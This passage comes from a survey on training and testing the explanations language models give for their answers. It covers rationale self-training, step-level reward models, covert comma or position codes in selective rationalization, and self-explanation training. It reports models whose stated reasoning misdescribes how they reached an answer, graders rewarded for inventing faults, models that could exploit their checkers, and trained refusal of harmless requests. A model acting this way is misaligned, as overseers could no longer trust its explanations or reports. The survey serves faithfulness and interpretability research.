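4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then go back to the first step with the improved model.

The loop stops when accuracy stops rising. Without the hints, it approximates reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. If x is a question, y its correct answer, and r and ŷ are the rationale and answer that the model samples, the expected reward changes with the model's parameters in the direction

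Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)]

The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts contribute nothing, which is equivalent to discarding them. R1-Zero learned nothing from a question when all its attempts failed, and the hints are a way around this problem.

| Model | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-J with ten example rationales in the prompt | 36.6% |
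| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% |
| GPT-J after the loop, without hints | 68.8% |
| GPT-J after the loop, with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% |

By the end, the training data included rationales for 86.7% of the questions. Hints helped less with school mathematics problems. Accuracy on these was 5.8% after training on answers alone, 10.1% after the loop without hints and 10.7% after the loop with hints. Hints did speed up learning to add long numbers. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%.

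Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly, and were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationale to a human one from CoS-E. Zelikman and colleagues see this as evidence that it is hard to get good rationales from crowdworkers, not that the model explains as well as people can. For example, one human rationale for why fungus grows in caves was the unrelated sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys."

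The method's weakness is that it checks only the answer. In one question, a squirrel ran up to its home, and the model has to name what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that the answer must be a place where a small dog would bark, that squirrels are not small dogs, and that the answer is therefore "tree". The reasoning is useless, but "tree" is right, so the rationale goes into the training data.

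Such rationales pass the filter more often when a question has fewer options. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 40 questions out of 100 and guesses the rest. With five options, about 12 of its 60 guesses will be right, so 12 of the 52 rationales the filter keeps (23%) will be unsound. With two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", about 30 guesses will be right, so 30 of the 70 rationales kept (43%) will be unsound. The researchers call filtering out bad reasoning in such tasks an open problem. A developer who wants rationales for film reviews or hate speech shouldn't rely on this filter alone.

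Sampling more varied attempts doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers raised the temperature, the model more often reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and its written working for sums became nonsensical.

### Labelling each step

A reader who checked the squirrel rationale line by line would have rejected it. Developers can train a process reward model to do this checking by scoring each step of a reasoning trace, but the step labels needed for training are hard to get.

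In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for competition mathematics problems and mark each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. The annotators produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. To save effort, the researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, since that model must have misjudged at least one step. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

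The finished model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose the best of many solutions to each problem, it was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 newer exam questions, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, removed the annotators. They defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To score a step, a second model continues the solution from that point N times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one:

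soft score = continuations that reach the right answer / N

hard score = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

Suppose a solution to 36 + 59 begins "Round 59 up to 60, so 36 + 60 = 96." The second model continues from there eight times. Six continuations subtract the extra 1 and reach 95, while two omit this step and answer 96. The soft score is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard score is 1, which is reasonable for a correct step.

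Now suppose the solution begins "6 + 9 = 14" instead. Seven continuations build on the mistake, but one corrects it and reaches 95. The soft score falls to 0.125, but the hard score is still 1, so the wrong step is labeled "correct". More continuations make this more likely. If a model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of four continuations will succeed in 34% of cases, and at least one of eight in 57%. This fits the researchers' comparison of hard scores with their own labels for 160 steps, in which accuracy was 86% with four continuations and declined with more.

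*Math-Shepherd* found that a model trained on automatic labels chose better solutions than one trained on the 800,000 human labels. But the automatic dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from the same kind of model that was being tested, whereas the human labels were for solutions written by GPT-4.

A later comparison favours human labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on four sets of step labels, then tested how well each version found the first wrong step in a solution and how often the solution it picked from eight had the right final answer.

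| Source of step labels | Solutions labelled | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answer when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Success of continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Success of continuations, older data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even though there were fewest of them. The differences in choosing solutions were small, and none of the four models beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The researchers explain that the success of continuations predicts whether a solution will end well, which isn't the same as whether the current step is correct. A test that counts only final answers also favors models that tolerate flawed reasoning. The error-finding column is therefore the better guide to which labels help produce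 sound rationales.

### What has replaced these labels

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the continuations located the error in the same place. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Many newer checkers first write a critique of a step and then score the step from that critique, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes. These checkers need far fewer step labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), one trained on as few as 8,000 outperformed conventional checkers trained on far more. *ScalePRM* (2025) goes further, presenting a method that produces step labels without annotators or known answers.

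*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports using a general-purpose model to choose between possible actions at each step of an agent's task. On TauBench, a set of such tasks, the success rate rose from 48.7% with one candidate action per step to 55.7% with nine. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes another approach that derives step rewards from outcome labels while the model trains, so nobody has to label steps. The survey notes that automatic step labels can still be worse than those from people or model judges.

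All these checkers are models, so the model they supervise can learn to exploit their mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises this objection and replaces the learned checker with fixed rules that check, for example, whether a step returns the right type of result. Rules are harder to fool, but nobody has a rule for judgments of relevance such as whether a squirrel is relevant to a barking dog.

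Agreement between labellers depends on the kind of step being judged. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to search for information before answering, using steps labelled automatically. On 50 attempts also labelled by hand, the two sets of labels agreed 84% of the time. A comparison by type of step, apparently with a stronger model's labels, found high agreement for answers (a kappa of 0.82), moderate agreement for searches (0.52) and close to chance agreement for reasoning (0.12), though reasoning made up only a tenth of the steps. The paper attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds something useful. Judging a free-text explanation involves much the same question.

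### People who check or edit drafts

People can correct rationales that a model has drafted, instead of writing them all or leaving them all to the model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs, which DeepSeek-AI had left out of R1's training. Experts first scored a sample of proofs. As proofs became harder and their errors subtler, the grading model wrote several analyses of each one, and people reviewed the faults it listed. The researchers say this is easier than finding faults from scratch.

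This review was also easier for models, so the team automated it. The grading model wrote several analyses of a proof, and further model runs voted on whether the reported faults were real. If the votes confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

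Separating the writer from the checker seems to matter. A model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to call it correct even when a separate grader easily found flaws.

People who check drafts may also accept too much. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers inspected 450 automatic labels for reasoning steps and corrected 46, or about 10%. They could see each label before judging it, so the correction rate may understate how often they would have disagreed if they had labelled the steps themselves first.

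There is good evidence that a model's reasons can sway people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday questions, each with the right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. People read one or both arguments about an answer, then rated how plausible it was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The team collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ones from people who had seen no arguments. The table shows the average change.

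| Arguments shown | Right answers, social situations | Wrong answers, social situations | Right answers, general knowledge | Wrong answers, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

An argument against a right answer lowered its rating by more than a point, although these were common-sense questions that people hardly need help with. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers and, surprisingly, lowered those of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that calling an obvious answer "plausible" in an argument for it makes it sound less certain than it is.

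In an annotation task, a draft usually supports the label the model proposed. If that label is wrong, the row for favourable arguments suggests that the draft will make the error harder to notice. The participants only rated answers, but an editor has to read the draft too. Annotators should therefore record their own label and main reason before they see the model's. A developer can also mix in some drafts that defend wrong labels and count how many the annotators approve. If they approve most of them, the dataset is effectively machine-written, even if it is described as human-edited.

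### Testing whether the steps are needed

A rationale can be correct and still be mostly padding. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, studied this in rationales for judging whether claims on social media are real or fake. They had large models write rationales for 316,000 fact-checked claims, often with more than ten steps each, to train a smaller model. To measure what each step contributed, they deleted it and recalculated the probability p of the verdict:

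contribution = log p with all the steps − log p without this step

Suppose a model gives the verdict "fake" a probability of 0.90 after reading the full rationale. Without the step that traces a photograph to an older event, the probability falls to 0.60, so that step contributes ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. Without a step about the tone of the post, the probability rises to 0.95, so that step contributes ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.05. The first step is useful, and the second counts slightly against the verdict.

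In rationales that reached the right verdict, an average of 42.85% of the steps contributed negatively, and most of the others contributed almost nothing. In rationales that reached the wrong verdict, 41.55% of the steps contributed negatively. Keeping only rationales with correct verdicts, as in the GPT-J experiment, therefore does little to remove unhelpful steps.

To test sufficiency, the researchers ranked the steps by contribution and counted how many of the top steps they needed to support the verdict about as well as the full rationale did. Two steps were enough in about 2.8% of cases, and four or fewer were enough in about 12.9%. The formula is stricter than it looks because it multiplies a negative logarithm by 0.99, so the selected steps must support the verdict slightly better than the full rationale does.

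Models built for long reasoning did worse than ordinary ones. They checked more details, and a single doubtful detail was often enough for a verdict of "fake". In nearly half of the rationales from gpt-oss-120b, one of these models, almost every step contributed negatively.

Wang and colleagues used these scores to select 200,000 of 948,000 rationales, also favouring lines of argument that recurred across several rationales for the same claim. Small models became about 23% more accurate after fine-tuning on the selection. That gain includes the benefit of fine-tuning itself, not just of the selection.

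Like erasing words, this test can make two steps look unnecessary when both contain the same decisive fact. It also measures how much a step helps the small model that will be trained on it. The large model that wrote the rationale may have relied on different steps, so a high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

### Inherited bias

Replacing annotators with a model doesn't remove human bias, because the model learned from text that people wrote. For example, OpinionFinder's developers trained it on news articles, which are mostly negative in tone, and its highlights matched human ones much better in negative film reviews (an F-score of 59.5) than in positive ones (31.9).

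Keeping only the rationales that lead to right answers can strengthen a bias. Zelikman and colleagues warn that their method will amplify any prejudice that helps a model guess a dataset's answers. Hints make this worse, because the model then has to justify biased answers that it might never have given by itself.

They also offer some encouraging examples, but one is less reassuring than they suggest. When asked where a woman should store her sunglasses, the model wrote that people store sunglasses in purses and answered "purse". The rationale doesn't mention gender, but the answer may still depend on it. A developer could test this by changing "woman" to "man" in the question. The researchers acknowledge that a model could write unbiased rationales and still choose its answers in a biased way.

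Using one model to write a whole dataset is also like using a single annotator. Any tendency the model has will affect every rationale, and there will be no rationales from another source to reveal it. Using several models would add variety, but they were trained on much of the same text and may reproduce the same assumptions.

### Correct traces that don't explain the answer

A trace can end in the right answer without being the reason the model gave it. In an unusually clear example from the GPT-J experiment, a question says that Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and asks where he might have been. The dataset's answer, which the researchers had marked as a hint, is "train station". The model wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, and that the answer is therefore "train station". That reason supports "airport", so the model must have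 taken its answer from the hint. The training data would omit the hint, so nothing there would show where the answer came from.

Most unfaithful traces are harder to spot because the reason fits the answer. In the more recent work on grading proofs, Shao and colleagues at first rewarded their grading model only for giving the same score as an expert. If the model correctly scored a proof 0.5, it received a reward of 1, even if the fault it described didn't exist. They then multiplied this reward by a second model's rating of whether the faults were real and justified the score. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

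The grading model had evidently reached equally accurate scores with worse reasons. The rating comes from the same model that supplied the reward, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The new reward makes the written reasons more accurate about the proof, which helps a mathematician correct it, but it doesn't establish that those reasons, even when they identify a real fault, are what led the model to its score.

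Anthropic's addition study is still the strongest evidence that a model's rationale can misdescribe how the model reached its answer, because the researchers could examine Claude's internal computation. Claude explained that it had carried the 1, but it had added the numbers in a different way. Its explanation would pass both a check of the final answer and a step-by-step check by a person or another model.

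GPT-J answered 72.5% of questions correctly when trained to write rationales first and 60.0% when trained to answer directly, so writing rationales must have affected many of its answers. But the average gain doesn't show which answers depended on their rationales, or which steps in the rationales mattered. A developer can use machine-written rationales to train a more accurate model, and can show them to users as arguments for an answer once someone has checked them. Presenting them as a record of how the model decided requires separate evidence from the model that made the decision.

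## Deriving explanations from the model's own behaviour

Erasure removes words from the input and runs the model again. The results can test an explanation, and they can also replace the annotator's rationale as the training target. For the Marlow review, the explainer would then have to learn to name "Marlow", and naming "tedious" would count as a mistake even though it is the better reason to dislike the film.

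An explainer trained on the model's own behaviour is no longer rewarded for guessing what a person would highlight. But it can only be as good as the measurements of that behaviour, some of which are poor.

### Selecting part of the input

One early approach made the explanation part of the classifier. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used a selector and a predictor, much like Carton and colleagues' later system, but trained them together without human highlights. The predictor sees only the words the selector passes on, which should be few but enough to give nearly the same prediction as the full text.

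The loss, which *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes, combines prediction error with penalties for long and scattered selections:

loss = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks

A break is a point where the selection starts or stops. Suppose "negative" is 0, the penalty per selected word (λ₁) is 0.02 and the penalty per break (λ₂) is 0.01. If the selector sends the predictor all seven words of "Another Marlow film, and a tedious one" and the predictor outputs 0.05, the loss is 0.0025 + 0.14 = 0.1425. If it sends only "tedious" and the predictor outputs 0.10, the loss is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05, so training favours the single word. Training would favour "Marlow" just as much if the predictor did equally well with it, which a developer looking for shortcuts would want to know.

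According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), this method performed about as well as a model that read the full text, while selecting no more than 30% of it in most cases. In *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019) built a related system for beer and hotel reviews. They report that training on prediction error alone, without such penalties, gives meaningless selections.

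The predictor receives only the words the selector picks, so its output can't depend directly on any others. This is a stronger guarantee than an attention score gives. But the selector processes the whole text, so its choice can depend on words it leaves out.

### A code in place of a reason

A capable selector can infer the label itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of tokens. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a selector that picks one comma from every negative text and one full stop from every positive one. The predictor soon learns which label each mark stands for. The loss is very low because the selection is as short as possible and the predictions are accurate, but the comma does not explain why a review is negative.

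Researchers call this degeneration, and it happens in practice. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) cites an experiment in which a selector given another classifier's predicted label developed a punctuation code of this kind. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that in most cases the selector developed a code based on position, eventually choosing the first sentence for one class and any later sentence for the other.

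A comma used as a code passes a test of sufficiency, because the predictor needs nothing else, but it fails a test of comprehensiveness. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out that a selector using a code leaves the useful words unselected, so another classifier could still predict the label from them. Penalising the selector when this happens removes the advantage of the code. A developer can also expose both of the codes above by counting which words and positions the selector chooses for each label, which takes a few minutes.

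Cleaning the data doesn't solve the problem, because the selector can create spurious correlations even in a clean dataset. Commas may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector picks them only from negative ones, the predictor can identify a negative review from a comma alone. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) traces degeneration to correlations of this sort.

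### Training a model on measurements of its own computation

A developer can't easily rebuild an existing language model as a selector and a predictor. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned language models to answer questions about a target model, and ran experiments on the target to find the right answers.

Some of the questions are about activations, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each token at each layer. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with a particular kind of text.

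| Question | How the researchers find the answer | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does this feature represent? | Find texts in which the feature is active, and choose the description that best predicts where it is active | "City names", for a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" |
| What does swapping an activation do? | Run the model on "Paris is the capital of", but insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of" | The output changes to "Italy" |
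| What does removing part of the input do? | Run the model with and without that part | The answer changes to C |

If q is a question and E is the measured answer, the training loss is the average of

−log p(E | q)

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. Developers use the same loss to train models to imitate people, so the only thing that has changed is where the target text comes from.

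Li and colleagues studied the removal of input by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest year, and the options are Venus (A), Mars (B), Mercury (C) and Earth (D).

| Hint | Target's answer with the hint | Target's answer without it | What the explainer should output |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | C | The answer would change to C |
| C | C | C | The answer would remain C |

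An annotator would explain both rows by writing that Mercury is closest to the sun, but the explainer has to tell them apart. The researchers worded the hints so that about half of them changed the target's answer, because otherwise an explainer could do well by always giving the same response.

The next table shows how often explainers gave exactly the right answer about Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

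| Explainer | Removing a hint | Swapping an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer. Simply asking a model like this one whether a hint influenced it is therefore close to useless.

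The target model for feature descriptions was Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored each description out of 100 for its similarity to a reference description. The researchers also tested the explainers on whole activations, which had not been in their training data, by measuring how well each description predicted where the activation pattern would be strong.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
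|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with pre-trained conversion of activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar feature in the training data and repeats its description. Li and colleagues report that self-explanation achieved comparable results with 0.8% of the data, or 1,024 features per layer. Self-explanation had a slightly lower similarity score than the baseline, about 54 against 58.5, but did better on the other three measures.

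Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can explain its own computation better than another model can. The table's results for closely related models suggest a more modest interpretation. Llama 3 8B did as well as the target because their activations are almost the same, so it could read the target's nearly as easily as its own. In the hint task, an explainer can do well by answering the question as if the hint weren't there, and a copy of the target would naturally give the target's answer without examining its own reasoning. For swapped activations, the trained Qwen3-8B still got 59.9% right when the researchers left the activation out of the question, so most of its success came from the surrounding text.

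This means that a developer shouldn't trust a model's explanation of its own behaviour merely because the model produced it. This doesn't make the explanations any less accurate.

### Training on the most influential word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built training explanations from a simpler measurement. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a "redacted" marker and recalculated the probability of the model's original label:

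influence of a word = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the word)

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.92 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.40 when "hate" is removed. The difference, 0.52, is the influence of "hate". If no other word scores higher, the explanation is based on "hate" and can take one of three styles. An attribution names the word, a redaction repeats the sentence with the word blanked out, and a counterfactual replaces the word to change the label, as in "I love waking up early".

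They fine-tuned two versions of Tulu 2, an openly available language model, on 50,000 such explanations at a time, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions so the models would keep their other skills. An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the model's label. The table shows the share of the larger version's explanations that were faithful before and after training.

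| Task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| Natural language inference | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| News topics | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Seven of the nine shares rose. Training on correct labels alone mostly gave little improvement or made the explanations less faithful, so the gains come from the explanations themselves.

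Most explanations failed the test even after training, and the training explanations were not much better. For sentiment, removing the most influential word changed the larger model's label in only 30.4% of cases, because a sentence often contains more than one reason for its label.

The gains transferred best for attributions. When the sentiment model could name any number of words, the faithful share still rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. A model trained to name influential words in social media posts also improved by 7.2 percentage points on natural language inference and 4.4 on news topics. Redaction and counterfactual training did not transfer reliably to new tasks, but learning one style tended to improve the others, which suggests that the model had learned something about which words mattered and not just a format.

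Building the training explanations took 21 hours of computing on one graphics processor for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. At the pace of DeYoung and colleagues' film-review annotators, 30 hours of annotation would produce 360 human rationales.

### Predicting what the model would do

Naming one word is a very limited explanation. To judge free-text explanations, researchers increasingly use counterfactual simulatability, whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs. In the lender example, the model's stated reason for the refusal was low income, but the real cause was the postcode. A reader who believes the stated reason will predict approval at a higher income, and running the model on the changed application will show that this prediction is wrong.

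Some of the reader's predictions would be right without any explanation, so researchers measure the improvement. A common version is

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11.0% to 36.5% across the models tested, with other language models as the readers. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the readers' wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore contain some information about a model's behaviour, even without special training.

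Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair concern the same Wikipedia passage. Given a small model's answer to one question, GPT-5-mini predicted that model's answer to the other, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

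| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Measured evidence, rewritten fluently by a model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

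The researchers identified influential sentences and tokens by altering the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Sentences helped far more than single tokens, which mean little out of context. Making the measured evidence more fluent removed most of its value, so an explanation that reads well may be less informative about the model.

Step-by-step reasoning ranked first, but much of its advantage depends little on which model wrote it. When Hong and Roth gave the reader Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average. In one case, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, which would help anyone predict that a competent model would decline to answer.

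The follow-up questions used in the comparison may also be unrelated to the reason for the original answer. The comparison measures whether an explanation is generally informative, not whether it identifies a cause. A developer interested in causes should change the factor the explanation names, such as the income in the loan application.

Testing explanations on language models is convenient, but the explanations are usually for people, so it is worth testing them on people too before relying on any of these scores. Hong and Roth included human participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

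### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

A score for how well an explanation predicts a model's behaviour can also serve as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026) applied this to reasoning traces in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added cues to questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and ran the model with and without the cue. A second model then read the trace from the cued question and tried to predict the answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its trace up to ten times to state the cue's influence more directly. Training made the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

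With gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model than those in the experiments above, this raised the second model's score by 35 points. The score rewards both detecting when the cue mattered and avoiding false alarms. On more general changes to the question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most", accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an answer. The trained model may defer to professors as much as before, since the method only rewards it for reporting this.

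*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis et al., 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe general rules of its own behaviour, such as when it refuses requests that involve discrimination. A panel of model judges scored whether each rule fitted what Llama did. To test the rules, another model used them to write new requests that, according to them, Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards, because its stated rules had become more accurate.

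When Pres and colleagues rewarded consistency alone, the model often gave the rule "be safe" for everything, which fits almost any response and is therefore useless for predicting one. They had to add a more structured question, extra rewards, and judges with conflicting moral views, who would disagree about vague rules. The training data must also include requests that the model refuses, or the part of the rule about refusals will go untested.

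Training can also improve consistency by changing the behaviour to fit the explanation. Pres and colleagues did this and reduced the success rate of a set of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. A safety team might welcome that trade-off, but someone investigating why the original model misbehaved would have changed the behaviour they were trying to explain. The developer has to decide whether the explanation or the behaviour may change, and hold the other fixed.

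*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. Its system searches real conversations for surprising behaviour and investigates each case by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. It had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

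At $1 to $2 each, 10,000 investigations would cost $10,000 to $20,000, compared with about $130,000 for 10,000 clinical rationales at 2019 prices. The two provide different information, since a doctor cannot learn whether a drug works from prompt edits.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially on new conversations, transcripts from a different source and questions with planted hints. They predicted about as well as a much stronger model that read the same transcripts. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

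They also tested whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' conclusion. The result on varied, natural prompts seems the better guide for developers, who can probably use whichever model is cheapest to train as the explainer.

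### When the measurement is wrong

The reliability of a measured explanation depends on the experiment behind it. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive evidence. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time at random. One run before an edit and one after it will disagree 50% of the time, even if the edit has no effect. Karvonen and colleagues therefore sampled 30 responses to each prompt. They counted an edit as a cause only if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant only if the change was at most 15 points.

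Edits can also change more than the investigator intended. Rewriting a sentence to remove a hint may alter its tone or length, and blanking out a word gives the model text that people rarely write. Some behaviour has no stable cause. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases, including stories in which the main character's name changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt.

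Anyone can check whether removing a hint changes a model's answer, but a feature has to be described in words, and in Li and colleagues' data a language model wrote the descriptions. This brings back human concepts, because the describing model learned its vocabulary from people and will use categories that people have names for, even if the target model doesn't use those categories. If it labelled a feature that responds to African-American English "rude language", the explainer would learn to repeat that label.

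The descriptions also contain clear mistakes. Li and colleagues read 100 of the explainer's answers that received the lowest score. They attributed 43.5% of these scores to poor reference labels and another 11% to the judge. In one case, the reference label described a feature as technical terms related to computing, while the explainer described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. The feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", so the explainer was right even though its answer received the lowest score.

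Across all the test features, the explainer's descriptions predicted activity slightly better than the reference labels, scoring 45.1 against 43.3. Training apparently averaged out some of the labels' errors, as it did for the chess models that learned from weak players. Training can't be expected to remove errors that the labelling model makes consistently.

### Questions without a measurable answer

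The methods above work best on narrow questions, such as whether the answer would change without a particular hint or which single word matters most. The drop from 35 points to 2 in Hase and Potts's results shows how much easier it is to explain a planted cue than ordinary reasoning. People usually ask broader questions, such as why a model recommended one treatment over another, which can't be answered by making a single edit.

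The questions that do have measurable answers are also somewhat circular, because anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model can find out what would happen without an explanation. A trained explainer saves time and may suggest causes that the developer hadn't considered, but it matters most where nobody can run the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, without saying so. Success on measurable questions is a weak reason to trust an explainer on questions like that.

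Reading the model's activations has not yet solved this problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model three tools for doing so, but none improved its predictions about natural behaviour, although all three had helped in earlier work on models with deliberately implanted quirks. The tools usually detected both the concept in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Without that connection, knowing that a feature represents city names doesn't show whether it affected the answer. One tool's descriptions explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

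### Explaining a model that training has changed

Fine-tuning a model to explain itself changes the model, so the explanations may describe the model as it was before training. Doi and colleagues write that training caused no significant drop in accuracy, but their figures appear to show that attribution training cut the larger model's accuracy on news topics from 81.5% to 59.7%. Less certain predictions are easier to overturn, so some of the apparent gain in faithfulness may come from a less stable classifier. Measuring how often redacting random words changes the prediction, before and after training, would show how much.

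Li and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the target model unchanged and training a separate copy to explain it. This is safer if a company has already tested and released the target, although it means running two models.

If one model has to do both jobs, the developer can penalise changes in behaviour during training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used the loss

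loss = explanation loss + λ × change in behaviour

The change in behaviour is the difference between the old and new models' probabilities for their answers. All the training explanations described the original model. Even with the penalty, the trained model behaved differently from the original on some inputs, so its explanations there could match either the old behaviour or the new. They matched the new behaviour in 79% of these cases for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old model better.

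Guo and colleagues also altered the model's activations. Changes that shifted its answers tended to shift its explanations in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is unusually good evidence that an explanation shares some of the computation behind the answer.

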